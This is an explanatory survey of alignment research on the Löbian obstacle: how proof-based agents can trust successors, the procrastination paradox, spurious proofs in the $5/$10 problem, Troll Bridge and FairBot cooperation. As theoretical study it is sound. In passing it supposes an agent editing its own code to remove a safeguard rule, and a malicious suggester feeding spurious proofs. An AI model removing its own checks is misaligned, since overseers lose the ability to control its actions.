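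Weaver also suggests redefining G so that an exhaustive search that finds no solution counts as an acceptable outcome. The parent can then prove success for any search that is guaranteed to finish. But this is nearly the same as "G or ∅", except that the successor must complete its search before giving up. A report of failure after a complete search is more useful than silence, but it doesn't achieve the original goal, such as cooling an overheating plant.

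A third possibility, also Weaver's, is to forbid the successor from acting at all. It then becomes a theorem-proving assistant, and his assertibility predicate already lets the parent act on an assistant's results. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean making some parts of its code off limits. The parent keeps control but has to carry out every action itself. A proof that some agent will act can still be wrong if the reasoning behind it is unsound. In the procrastination paradox, every agent leaves the action to the next, so none of them acts.

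### Endless chains of trust

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes research on the Löbian obstacle as a search for conditions under which an agent can reason about its successors without falling into inconsistency or conservatism. Several simple repairs avoid conservatism only too well. For instance, one might let the agent take an action b if it satisfies a condition C(b), defined so that

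C(b) ↔ (b → G) ∨ □C(b).

T proves C(b) for every b, even though C(b) seems to mean that b is good, or provably good, or provably provably good, and so on. The definition immediately gives T ⊢ □C(b) → C(b), and T then proves C(b) by Löb's theorem. The agent may therefore do anything, including writing 3 and 5 and losing $1,000.

Another idea is to replace the shrinking chain of theories with one that never ends. Let U₀ be T plus axioms stating that whatever U₁ proves is true, let U₁ be T plus the same axioms about U₂, and so on. Each agent would trust the next, and none would have to trust its own theory. But the theories differ only in their numbering. Adding 1 to every index turns a proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁, and U₀ can prove this. So for any sentence that doesn't mention the indices, such as 0 = 1, U₀ can prove that if U₀ proves the sentence, the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem,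 U₀ then proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair this chain by attaching a condition to each axiom. The resulting axioms are called descending soundness schemas. Take T to be PA, and let ZF be the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger. The axioms of Uₙ now have the form:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, then (Uₙ₊₁ proves φ → φ).

A finite check can determine whether the condition holds for any particular n. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every n, so every agent in the chain can fully trust the next. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for all n at once, since that would prove ZF consistent. Adding 1 to every index is therefore no longer safe, and the earlier contradiction disappears.

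To show that U₀ is consistent, suppose it is not. It then proves something false, so one of its axioms must be false. The ordinary axioms of T are true, so the false one must be an axiom about U₁. That axiom can be false only if its condition holds for n = 0 and U₁ also proves something false. The same reasoning applies to U₁, then to U₂, and so on, so the condition holds for every n, which means that ZF is consistent. A modest extension of PA can prove that the inconsistency of U₀ implies the consistency of ZF. If U₀ were inconsistent, that extension could also verify the contradiction and so prove that ZF is consistent, which it cannot do.

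This approach leaves U₀ with the false belief that ZF is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician accepts. If the condition held for every n, the shift of indices would work again and U₀ would contradict itself. U₀ can prove this, so it concludes that the condition fails for some n, which can happen only if ZF is inconsistent.

The false belief can lead to inaction. Suppose a device searches all possible proofs in ZF and writes 2 and 6 to the registers as soon as it finds a contradiction. An agent reasoning in U₀ can prove that the device will eventually write the right numbers, so if there is no deadline, the agent may hand the job to the device and stop. The registers will then stay at 0 forever. Proofs in U₀ that nothing bad will ever happen are more reliable. If U₀ proved such a claim and it were false, and a finite check could confirm the bad event, then PA would refute the claim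 and U₀ would be inconsistent. Given a correct world model, an agent reasoning in U₀ can therefore be right about safety and still be wrong about whether anything will get done.

Their other construction, parametric polymorphism, avoids the false belief. It adds a symbol κ to the language, standing for some whole number about which the theory says almost nothing. All agents reason in the same theory, T_κ, whose new axioms have the form:

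if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that relies on another agent's proof loses one unit of κ. Suppose each agent may act once it has proved that the results will be acceptable for κ steps. The parent knows that its successor will have such a proof, and concludes that the results of the successor's action will be acceptable for κ − 1 steps. The successor acts one step after the parent, so if that step is also acceptable, the parent has proved the κ steps it needs. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

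T_κ is consistent, by induction on κ. If κ = 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ = n. Then everything T_κ proves is true when κ = n. This is what the new axioms require when κ = n + 1, so they are true for that value too. Whatever T_κ proves therefore holds for every value of κ, and the designers may read "acceptable for κ steps" as "acceptable for any number of steps".

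The agent itself can't interpret it that way. The new axioms imply that if κ > 0, T_κ does not prove 0 = 1. A proof that κ > 0 would therefore give a proof that T_κ is consistent. So the agent cannot prove that κ is at least 1, and as far as it can tell, its guarantee may cover no time at all. If an operator asked for a proof that the successor would keep a plant safe for the next ten steps, this argument would not supply one.

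Weaver finds both constructions clever but "nonstandard" in flavour, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem. His own solution is also nonstandard, and uses an infinite list of symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each exactly 1 greater than the next. The i-th agent may act once it has proved that the action makes G assertible κᵢ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that G". Relying on a successor's proof adds one more "it is assertible that", which the parent can accommodate because its number is 1 greater than the successor's. No ordinary whole numbers fit the whole list, since if κ₁ were 7, κ₈ would be 0 and κ₉ would have to be negative. But any finite part of the list does have a solution, so adding the list creates no contradiction. All the agents can use one theory, but they prove only that G is assertible many times over, not G itself.

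### Replacing certainty with probability

Many people would respond that these difficulties come from demanding logical certainty, which nobody needs. Hibbard points out that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. He cites a critique by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter (2014), who found logical reasoning far less efficient than probabilistic methods for systems that interact with the real world.

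Hibbard also applies his argument about finite domains to successors, since a successor in a finite universe has only finitely many states. A theory's consistency is a claim about all possible proofs, and a finite domain has codes for only some of them. Such a theory therefore can't express its own consistency, and Hibbard has found no counterpart of Gödel's theorems for theories of this kind. But then the parent can't express "whatever my successor proves is true" in full generality either. It would have to work out case by case what the successor will do, which the Vingean principle was meant to make unnecessary.

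Reasoning with probabilities is a more promising solution. Suppose a parent is certain that its successor will write to the registers, and 99% confident that what it writes will be right. Writing is better than doing nothing when that confidence is above roughly 98%, so the parent can build the successor without proving line 2. The doubt doesn't necessarily grow with each generation, either. If all the successors reason in T, their trustworthiness depends on whether T is sound, so the parent needs to account for the possibility that T is unsound only once.

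Armstrong's observation about probabilistic reasoning makes this approach possible, but Demski and colleagues note that he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. One still has to explain how an agent should arrive at its 99%, especially when it is uncertain about mathematics and its own future reasoning.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Suppose the program is given an argument that some other argument exists for X being large. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of X before seeing that other argument. Weaver's machine could not make the comparable step from "there is a proof of A" to A. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent the estimating program from doing so, and the paper considers it plausible that such a program could trust itself. It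 adds that nobody can really investigate this without a clearer picture of how the program would work.

A better-developed approach, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published it in 2016. It did not by itself produce an agent that trusts its successors. According to the wiki article *Loeb's theorem*, the obstacle was a major focus at MIRI from about 2011 to 2016 and became much less important after logical induction was invented, which may be an accurate description of the researchers' interests.

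### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues try to fill this gap with theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. One agent trusts another, which may be a later stage of itself, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. This kind of trust does not require a proof that G will follow.

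Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an agent using UDT pays on heads, even though by then paying only loses it money. Since it already acts as it would have committed to act, it seems to have no reason to rewrite its code to bind its future actions.

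The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that behaves identically without it and has the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues admit that this is unsatisfying. The agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust, and a powerful agent can't feasibly choose every response in advance.

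Demski and colleagues then turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately and can therefore fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. The second theorem rules out such failures by assuming that if one policy is at least as good as another overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it believes its own decisions are good, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call unjustifiable.

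Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision rule, using five assumptions:

- A self-modifying action is worth the same as merely pretending to modify oneself while already being disposed to act in the new way.
- Each modification changes the agent's response to only one other observation, and cannot force further modifications.
- The agent is certain that the response it would choose separately for that observation is also the best one when it chooses both responses together.
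- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions the rule will select.
- The agent expects the response that comes out of its own joint maximisation to do at least as well as the best specific response it could name.

Suppose the agent considers a modification that would force some later response. By the first assumption, this is worth as much as pretending to modify itself and giving that response anyway. The best available pair of responses is worth at least as much. By the last assumption, the agent expects to do no worse if it waits and chooses the later response by maximising. By the third and fourth assumptions, it will do this if it doesn't modify itself, so the modification gains it nothing. The agent reaches this conclusion without predicting its later action, as the Vingean principle requires.

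Demski and colleagues present these results as mathematical sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. The limits on self-modification are severe. They hope to relax these limits but expect some to remain for agents that learn, because an agent cannot observe all the consequences of permanently changing itself in a finite time. The proof also needs probabilities about the agent's own probabilities. A framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013) handles these without contradiction, but no real computer could run it. The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which they consider close to a violation of the Vingean principle.

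The theorems are also limited as a guide to building better successors. They show that an agent has no reason to prefer self-modification, so an agent that never changes itself satisfies them. The model represents an agent by its responses and leaves out how long it takes to think, so it doesn't include a parent's motive to build a faster successor. The results depend on the agent's beliefs, so an agent that wrongly expects every action to end in disaster may do nothing and see no need to change.

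To make the theorems more realistic, Demski and colleagues want to allow for uncertainty about the results of long calculations. They start from logical induction, but its early beliefs can be almost anything, which is awkward for a decision theory that relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start. Earlier work by Demski and Martín Soto added conditions that made it possible to define a version of UDT in this setting, but did not produce a tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would.

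### Logics that block Löb's theorem

One can also keep logic and give up one of the rules that Löb's theorem depends on. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, does this for the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief. Write Bφ for "the agent believes φ". The theorem holds for belief if the agent can consider self-referential sentences, believes whatever the logic proves, and draws the consequences of its beliefs, and if it also has positive introspection:

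Bφ → BBφ.

In words, an agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ. This corresponds to rule D3 for provability.

The standard logic of belief includes positive introspection and requires that agents never believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that these two assumptions are inconsistent once self-referential sentences are allowed. Since the logic proves that the agent does not believe a contradiction, it proves B⊥ → ⊥. The agent believes whatever the logic proves, so B(B⊥ → ⊥) holds. By Löb's theorem for belief, B⊥ follows, which means the agent believes a contradiction. The most common logics of knowledge fail in a similar way, because they include the principle that whatever an agent knows is true.

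Ahrenbach's two replacement logics still require knowledge to be true and beliefs to be consistent, but drop positive introspection. In one, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open that it knows φ. The other has the weaker requirement that the agent's knowledge leave this open. Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem does not follow in either logic. The drawback is that an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it, which he considers realistic for humans and similar agents with limited information.

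It is harder to see how a proof-based agent could use one of Ahrenbach's logics. For such an agent, believing φ means having a proof of φ, and a finite check can confirm that the proof is valid. Any theory with enough arithmetic can describe that check, so it satisfies D3 whether or not the designer wants it to. To use one of these logics, the designer would have to let the agent act on something other than provability and explain why that was safe.

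More recent work on self-improving AI tends to accept this obstacle and settle for weaker guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that a consistent system cannot fully certify a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a bounded period. It argues that such limits restrict how far AI can improve itself but do not rule out self-improvement. The value of approximate trust depends on the size of the errors and the length of the chain of successors. If each successor could be up to 1% less reliable than its parent, a chain of 100 might end with an agent only 37% as reliable as the original.

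## An agent that can always press the button later

An agent that fully trusts its successors may leave a task to them forever. Fallenstein and Soares analysed this failure in an agent that compares every action with its fallback. Whether the task gets done depends heavily on the fallback.

### A suggester and a verifier

The agent has a fallback policy, which picks a default action f for whatever the agent observes. It also has a suggester, a program that looks for something better and that the designers don't need to trust. The suggester returns either an error or an action a together with a proof, in the theory T, of the target theorem

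EU(a) ≥ EU(f).

Here EU(a), a number between 0 and 1, is the expected utility of action a given the agent's latest observation. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes a, and otherwise it takes f. The agent never has to calculate EU. It only needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory, and that definition contains nearly all of the agent's world model.

If T is sound, this agent does at least as well in expectation as its fallback policy f, because it departs from f only when T proves that the replacement is no worse. The designers therefore have to trust T, the world model and the fallback, but they don't have to trust the suggester, however clever or unreliable it is. Fallenstein and Soares connect this with Ben Goertzel's aim of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A good suggester is meant to make the agent probably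 beneficial, and a fallback of doing nothing is meant to make it almost certainly not destructive. The guarantee also holds if the suggester returns only errors.

Comparing actions with the fallback makes it easier to get permission to act when the fallback is worse. With this comparison, a suggester in the overheating plant could offer 3 and 5 immediately, because losing $1,000 on a wrong setting is provably no worse than losing $5,000 by leaving the registers at 0.

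### When the action rewrites the agent

An action may also give the agent a new suggester and a new fallback. The suggester can justify this rewrite by proving that the new fallback would do at least as well as the old one, and that the new agent would do at least as well as the new fallback. The first claim is about the environment. The second repeats the designers' argument above, but now T has to prove it, which runs into the Löbian obstacle. If both versions of the agent reason in T, the argument works only if the new fallback is provably the worst of all possible policies.

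Fallenstein and Soares can describe a Gödel machine in the same terms, with a fallback of remaining a suggester-verifier agent and continuing to look for proofs. As in the asteroid example, the machine has trouble proving that a rewrite beats this fallback. T cannot prove its own consistency, and if T were inconsistent, the machine could later find a proof approving even the best possible policy. Proving that a rewrite beats doing nothing is much easier, because the value of doing nothing doesn't depend on later proofs.

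### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent has the goal of getting a button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same code. It might reason, "If I wait, at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is still fine. Either way, the button eventually gets pressed, so I can wait now." The agent waits, and because it reasons the same way at every later step, it never presses the button.

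Let 1 stand for pressing and 0 for waiting, with pressing as the fallback. Let b be the agent's action at the next step.

1. EU(1) = 1, because pressing achieves the goal.
2. EU(0) = EU(b), because waiting only moves the same choice to the next step.
3. Either b = 1 or □(EU(b) ≥ EU(1)), by the agent's code.
4. □(EU(b) ≥ EU(1)) → EU(b) ≥ EU(1), because T trusts its own proofs.
5. EU(b) ≥ EU(1), from lines 3 and 4.
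6. EU(0) ≥ EU(1), from lines 2 and 5.

Line 6 is the target theorem for waiting, so the verifier approves waiting. At the next step b is 0, and line 2 becomes EU(0) = EU(0), which is true whatever the value of waiting is. The value at each step depends on the value at the next, and no line of the argument uses the fact that a button nobody ever presses is worth nothing.

By Löb's theorem, a theory that trusts all its own proofs is inconsistent, but consistent theories can produce the paradox too. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repaired chain, each theory Uₙ is consistent and fully trusts Uₙ₊₁. The agent at step n reasons in Uₙ and can prove that the next agent will either press the button or have a proof in Uₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press it. Since Uₙ trusts Uₙ₊₁, the agent concludes that a later agent will press in either case, so it waits. If all the agents have time to find these proofs,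 none of them presses, and every theory in the chain has proved something false.

MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) includes a note by Yudkowsky on the paradox. According to Fallenstein and Soares, he used it to argue against one attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein later used another version against the probabilistic framework of Christiano and colleagues, which had almost the same problem. Replacing proofs with probabilities is therefore not enough to escape the paradox.

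*Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition like this, even though it looks circular because each theory's definition refers to the next and there is no last one. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reconstructs a very similar sequence that Albert Visser published in 1988, in which each theory assumes that everything the next one proves is true. Visser's theories are consistent, but they too prove false claims that something will eventually happen.

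### Changing the fallback

Now suppose the agent reasons at every step in ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice). Line 4 doesn't follow in ZFC, so the argument for waiting fails. The suggester has no valid proof to offer, so the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button.

If ZFC is sound, even a cleverer suggester could not find another proof that justifies waiting. The suggester is deterministic and sees the same thing at every step, so if it offered such a proof once, it would offer it every time. The agent would then never press the button, and the theorem that justified waiting would be false. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

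The obstacle helps only because the designers made pressing the fallback. Suppose they make waiting the fallback instead, which is more usual. The agent now needs a proof before it can press. This is easy to prove because pressing has utility 1, the highest possible, so ZFC proves EU(1) ≥ EU(0) without any information about what the agent would do later. But the suggester still has to supply the proof. If it returns errors, or keeps proposing to wait on the trivial ground that waiting is as good as waiting, the button stays unpressed.

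If the target theorem uses >, as in the original Gödel machine, even the best suggester fails. The agent would have to prove EU(1) > EU(0), which means proving that if it waits now it will never press. But if its suggester had such a proof now, it would have the same proof at the next step, and the agent would press then. Waiting one step would not have reduced its utility, so the theorem would be false. A sound theory therefore cannot prove the theorem, so the agent waits forever, and pressing would have been strictly better only because the agent never proves that it is.

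### Which claims a successor can hand on

The chain of Uₙ asks for a lot, since each theory must trust everything the next one proves. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, asks only that each theory prove the next one consistent. In this sequence, Vₙ is PA plus the single axiom

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Vₙ₊₁ is consistent.

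If ZFC is consistent, a finite check confirms the condition for each n, as with the Uₙ. So Vₙ proves Con(Vₙ₊₁), and a similar argument shows that all these theories are consistent. Every added axiom is therefore true, so the theories are also sound, unlike the Uₙ.

An agent can trust a theory's proofs that nothing bad ever happens if it knows that the theory is consistent. When the world model is computable, a finite calculation can show any bad event that occurs, so a theory that proved such a claim falsely would be inconsistent, as with the Uₙ. Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent, and therefore that any such claim provable in Vₙ₊₁ is true. An agent reasoning in Vₙ can therefore accept a successor's proof of permanent safety without having seen it, and the successor can do the same for the next agent. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world".

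Unlike the chain from T₇ down to T₀, this one never runs out, because its index counts up. Each successor does lose something, since Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent and Vₙ₊₁ can't prove that about itself. But every theory in the sequence contains PA, and Fallenstein shows that their proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, eventually stops falling.

The same reasoning fails for "the button is eventually pressed". If this claim is false, no finite calculation can show that it is, because a press could still come after any number of steps without one. A consistent theory can therefore prove the claim even when it is false. U₀ does this when it proves that the device searching for a contradiction in ZF will eventually find one. So knowing that a successor's theory is consistent gives an agent no reason to believe the theory's claims that something will eventually happen.

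A deadline removes the difficulty. Anyone can check "somebody presses the button by step 100" by running the world model for 100 steps, so Vₙ can trust a successor's proof of it. The agents may all wait until step 100, but the last one can't pass the task on and has to press.

Logicians knew before MIRI's work that sequences like Fallenstein's exist. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had each found one, answering a question from Haim Gaifman. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) constructs a sequence in which each theory also proves that the next is right about claims that something will eventually happen, as long as a finite check can recognise the event. The theories are artificial, but every claim of this form that they prove is true.

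Trust in "eventually" can therefore pass down a sequence without bringing the paradox back. Suppose the agents reason in Pakhomov and Walsh's theories, and each has a limited time to search for a proof that a later agent presses. If it finds no proof, it presses the button itself. If they all waited, each would have proved that a later agent presses, which would be false. These theories don't prove false claims of that kind, so at least one agent must run out of time before it finds a proof, and that agent presses.

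Pakhomov and Walsh also found that this fails for claims that combine "eventually" with "always", such as the claim that from some time on, the plant stays cool forever. No program can list an endless sequence of theories that are right about all such claims and that each prove the next one right about them. Removing the first theory from such a sequence leaves another of the same kind, so the assumption that one exists, together with some weak arithmetic, proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the assumption must then be inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh show that sequences of this kind exist if each theory may refer to the next by a definition that isn't computable. Such sequences would probably be of little use to an agent that learns about its successor by reading the successor's code.

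### Discounting the future

Fallenstein and Soares apply the Vₙ to agents that value later utility less. The agent receives some utility between 0 and 1 at each step t and gives it a weight γₜ, where the weights have a finite sum. The target theorem becomes

Σ γₜ EU(a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ EU(f, t),

where EU(a, t) is the expected utility at step t if the agent takes a now. Both sides are infinite sums, but if the theorem is false, a finite calculation shows it. After enough steps, so little weight remains that even perfect results from then on could not bring a up to what f has already earned. The theorem therefore amounts to "at every time, a can still catch up", which has the same form as a claim of permanent safety. An agent reasoning in Vₙ can trust a successor that proves it in Vₙ₊₁, provided that the utilities, the weights and their sum are all computable fractions.

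Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step from the press onwards and 0 before it, and the steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Pressing now earns 1 in total, while waiting one step earns at most 1/2. T can prove this without predicting what the agent will do later, so trust in a successor no longer justifies waiting. With discounting, the agent whose fallback is to wait and whose target theorem uses > also presses, because it can now prove that pressing is strictly better.

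With a discount, guaranteeing a minimum total reward also sets a deadline. With these weights, a successor that proves it will earn at least 1/8 in total must press by the fourth step. Agents can pass this kind of performance guarantee to their successors, but the target theorem doesn't require one. It only compares an action with the fallback, so if the fallback earns 0, the agent may also earn 0.

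The weights also have to shrink faster than the stakes grow, which Fallenstein and Soares ensure by keeping utility between 0 and 1. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) uses the name "procrastination paradox" for cases without such a limit. In one of them, an agent that maximises expected value can give up its winnings and pay a fee for another turn at a game with an infinite expected payout. The agent always accepts because it expects more from another turn than from keeping its winnings, so it loses money every time and never collects. Its mistake doesn't involve proofs or trust in a successor.

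### Whether the paradox matters for real agents

Sceptics point out that the original paradox needs infinitely many steps and an agent that doesn't care about delay. Many methods of reasoning go wrong in infinite problems, and no real machine will face one. If there is a last step, or a countdown that each agent must reduce, one of the agents presses the button.

Even a small risk of breakdown has the same effect. Fallenstein and Soares's general model includes a chance that the agent stops working as designed before its next step. Suppose this chance is 0.1% at each step and the button is worth nothing after a breakdown. Line 2 becomes EU(0) = 0.999 × EU(b), so waiting is worth at most 0.999, while pressing is worth 1. No consistent theory that includes these facts can prove that waiting is just as good.

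The main reply is that people see at once, even in the infinite case, that the button gets pressed only if somebody stops waiting. A method of reasoning that fails to show something so obvious may fail elsewhere too. Fallenstein and Soares add that the informal argument depends only on the agent trusting its successor enough, not on how the agent works.

The sceptics seem right about the agent's behaviour, as long as its designers include a deadline, a discount or a risk of breakdown. Their case is even stronger than they usually make it, because the Uₙ are wrong only about claims that no finite calculation can refute, and the discounted target theorem isn't one of those. An agent that discounts could therefore reason in these unsound theories and still compare its actions correctly. But a goal such as "cure the disease eventually" is easy to write without any of these protections, and an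 agent with that goal can postpone its task forever while proving at every step that it will eventually be done.

Discounting also gives the distant future little weight. If the weights fall by 1% per step, step 1,000 counts for about 1/23,000 as much as the first, and the agent might accept losing the whole plant then in exchange for a small gain today. Designers who want to avoid this could require two proofs, one that the plant is undamaged at every step, with no discount, and one that the action's discounted utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Agents reasoning in the Vₙ can pass on both kinds of claim. An agent that can't find both proofs would still have to use its fallback.

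## Two programs that decide by searching for proofs about themselves

An agent's world model may include the agent's own code. A proof about what an action would achieve can then depend on which action the agent will take, which depends on which proofs the agent finds. Löb's theorem applies to this kind of circular dependence. As a result, a simple program can take $5 when $10 is on offer, and two programs can cooperate even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first.

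### The $5 and $10 problem

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Write A for the bill it takes and U for the money it ends up with. The world is a short program that sets U equal to A. The agent can read this program and its own code. It spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form

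(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x > y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes its fallback, the $10.

One would expect the search to fail, since $10 is plainly more than $5. But let P be the statement

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose T proves P and the agent finds the proof.
2. The agent then takes the $5, because P says that this pays more.
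3. The first half of P is true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
4. The second half is also true, because an "if ... then" statement counts as true in logic whenever its "if" part is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
5. So if T proves P, then P is true.

This argument can be carried out in T from the definitions of the two programs, so T proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T also proves P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5.

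Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no mistake, and T can be sound. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More computing power makes the result worse here, because an agent with too little time to find the proof takes the $10 by default.

The register agent avoids this error. When it proves that writing certain numbers reaches the goal, it writes them, so the "if" part is true and the "then" part must be true too. A spurious proof can only concern an action the agent rejects. The error can occur when an agent uses such implications to compare its options, because soundness rules out false beliefs about the option it takes but still allows useless beliefs about the others.

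Changing the order of the search gives only partial protection. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that accepts the first proof it finds of what taking each bill yields, then takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the true amounts are easy to read off the world program. But if someone replaces that program with a more complicated one that provably pays the same, the proof of the true amounts gets longer while the spurious proof barely does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

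Checking proofs doesn't help either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and takes whatever action it shows to be best. A malicious proof searcher can supply a proof that is valid but spurious. Fallenstein and Soares's verifier, which was also meant to work with an untrusted suggester, is safe from this trick if EU(a) is defined by feeding a into the world model, since the model then gives a value for the $10 whether or not the agent takes it. This requires a clear boundary between the agent and the world, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that there may be none if the world contains copies of the agent or accurate predictions of it.

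Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent 95% sure of facing this problem can go wrong in the same way within that 95%, in reply to the common objection that a real agent is never certain what it will do. Uncertainty can also lead to bad reasoning. An agent that nearly always takes the left path may reason that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect going right to end badly.

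Over many repetitions, an agent could learn the real payoffs by occasionally choosing at random, as long as it can't predict when it will do so. But with the registers, each random guess would probably cost $1,000.

### A rule against predicting oneself

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* repairs the agent by adding a first step, in which the agent immediately takes any action that T proves it will not take. The post calls this playing "chicken with the universe". If there is no such action, the agent looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest one. The halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. The agent uses it to learn whether a proof exists, so it doesn't need to limit its search.

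Suppose T is sound and proves that taking the $10 yields $0. From the world program, T also proves that taking the $10 yields $10. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so T proves that it won't. The new rule then makes the agent take the $10, so T has proved something false. A sound T therefore contains no such spurious proof. It proves only the true payoffs, and the agent takes the $10.

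The rule also prevents the agent from proving what it will choose. A proof that it will take the $10 would show that it won't take the $5, so the rule would make it take the $5. The agent's designers can predict the choice if they assume that T is sound, but the agent can't make that assumption in T. In a version with a limited search, T does prove what the agent will do, because the program halts and anyone can trace its steps. But that proof has to be too long for the agent to find before it acts.

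This limits the use of a performance guarantee. The designers can prove that the agent will take the better bill, but the agent can't use that fact in its own plans or prove it to a partner beforehand. The rule also seems to deliberately undermine the agent's self-knowledge, and an agent able to edit its own code might remove it.

### Troll Bridge

In another problem, an agent is penalized if its own reasoning is faulty. The agent gets $5 for staying on its side of a bridge. Crossing earns it $10 if PA is consistent, but if PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets nothing. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields $10. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* presents an abstract version of this problem, without the troll.

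Let P now be "if the agent crosses, it gets nothing". Suppose PA proves P and the agent crosses. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields $10, and that proof and P together imply that it does not cross. PA can also prove that the agent does cross, by checking the proof that the agent found. PA is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P. The agent stays where it is and gets $5, although PA is consistent and the bridge is safe.

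A proof-based agent has a good reason not to cross, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent and PA can't prove its own consistency. Oddly, the agent also proves that crossing would end in an explosion, as though crossing could make PA inconsistent.

An agent that weighs risks by maximising expected value can also refuse to cross. Suppose it has a probabilistic form of the rule against predicting itself, so that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. The agent becomes certain, by a similar argument, that crossing would be worse than staying, so it refuses to cross even if an explosion would cost it a tiny fraction of a cent and a safe crossing would earn $10.

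### Why two FairBots cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

The prediction changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a single extra comment in its opponent's code would make it defect. It could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

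*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. A program that always defects has the same safety guarantee.

When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

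1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, from the code of the two programs.
2. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this.

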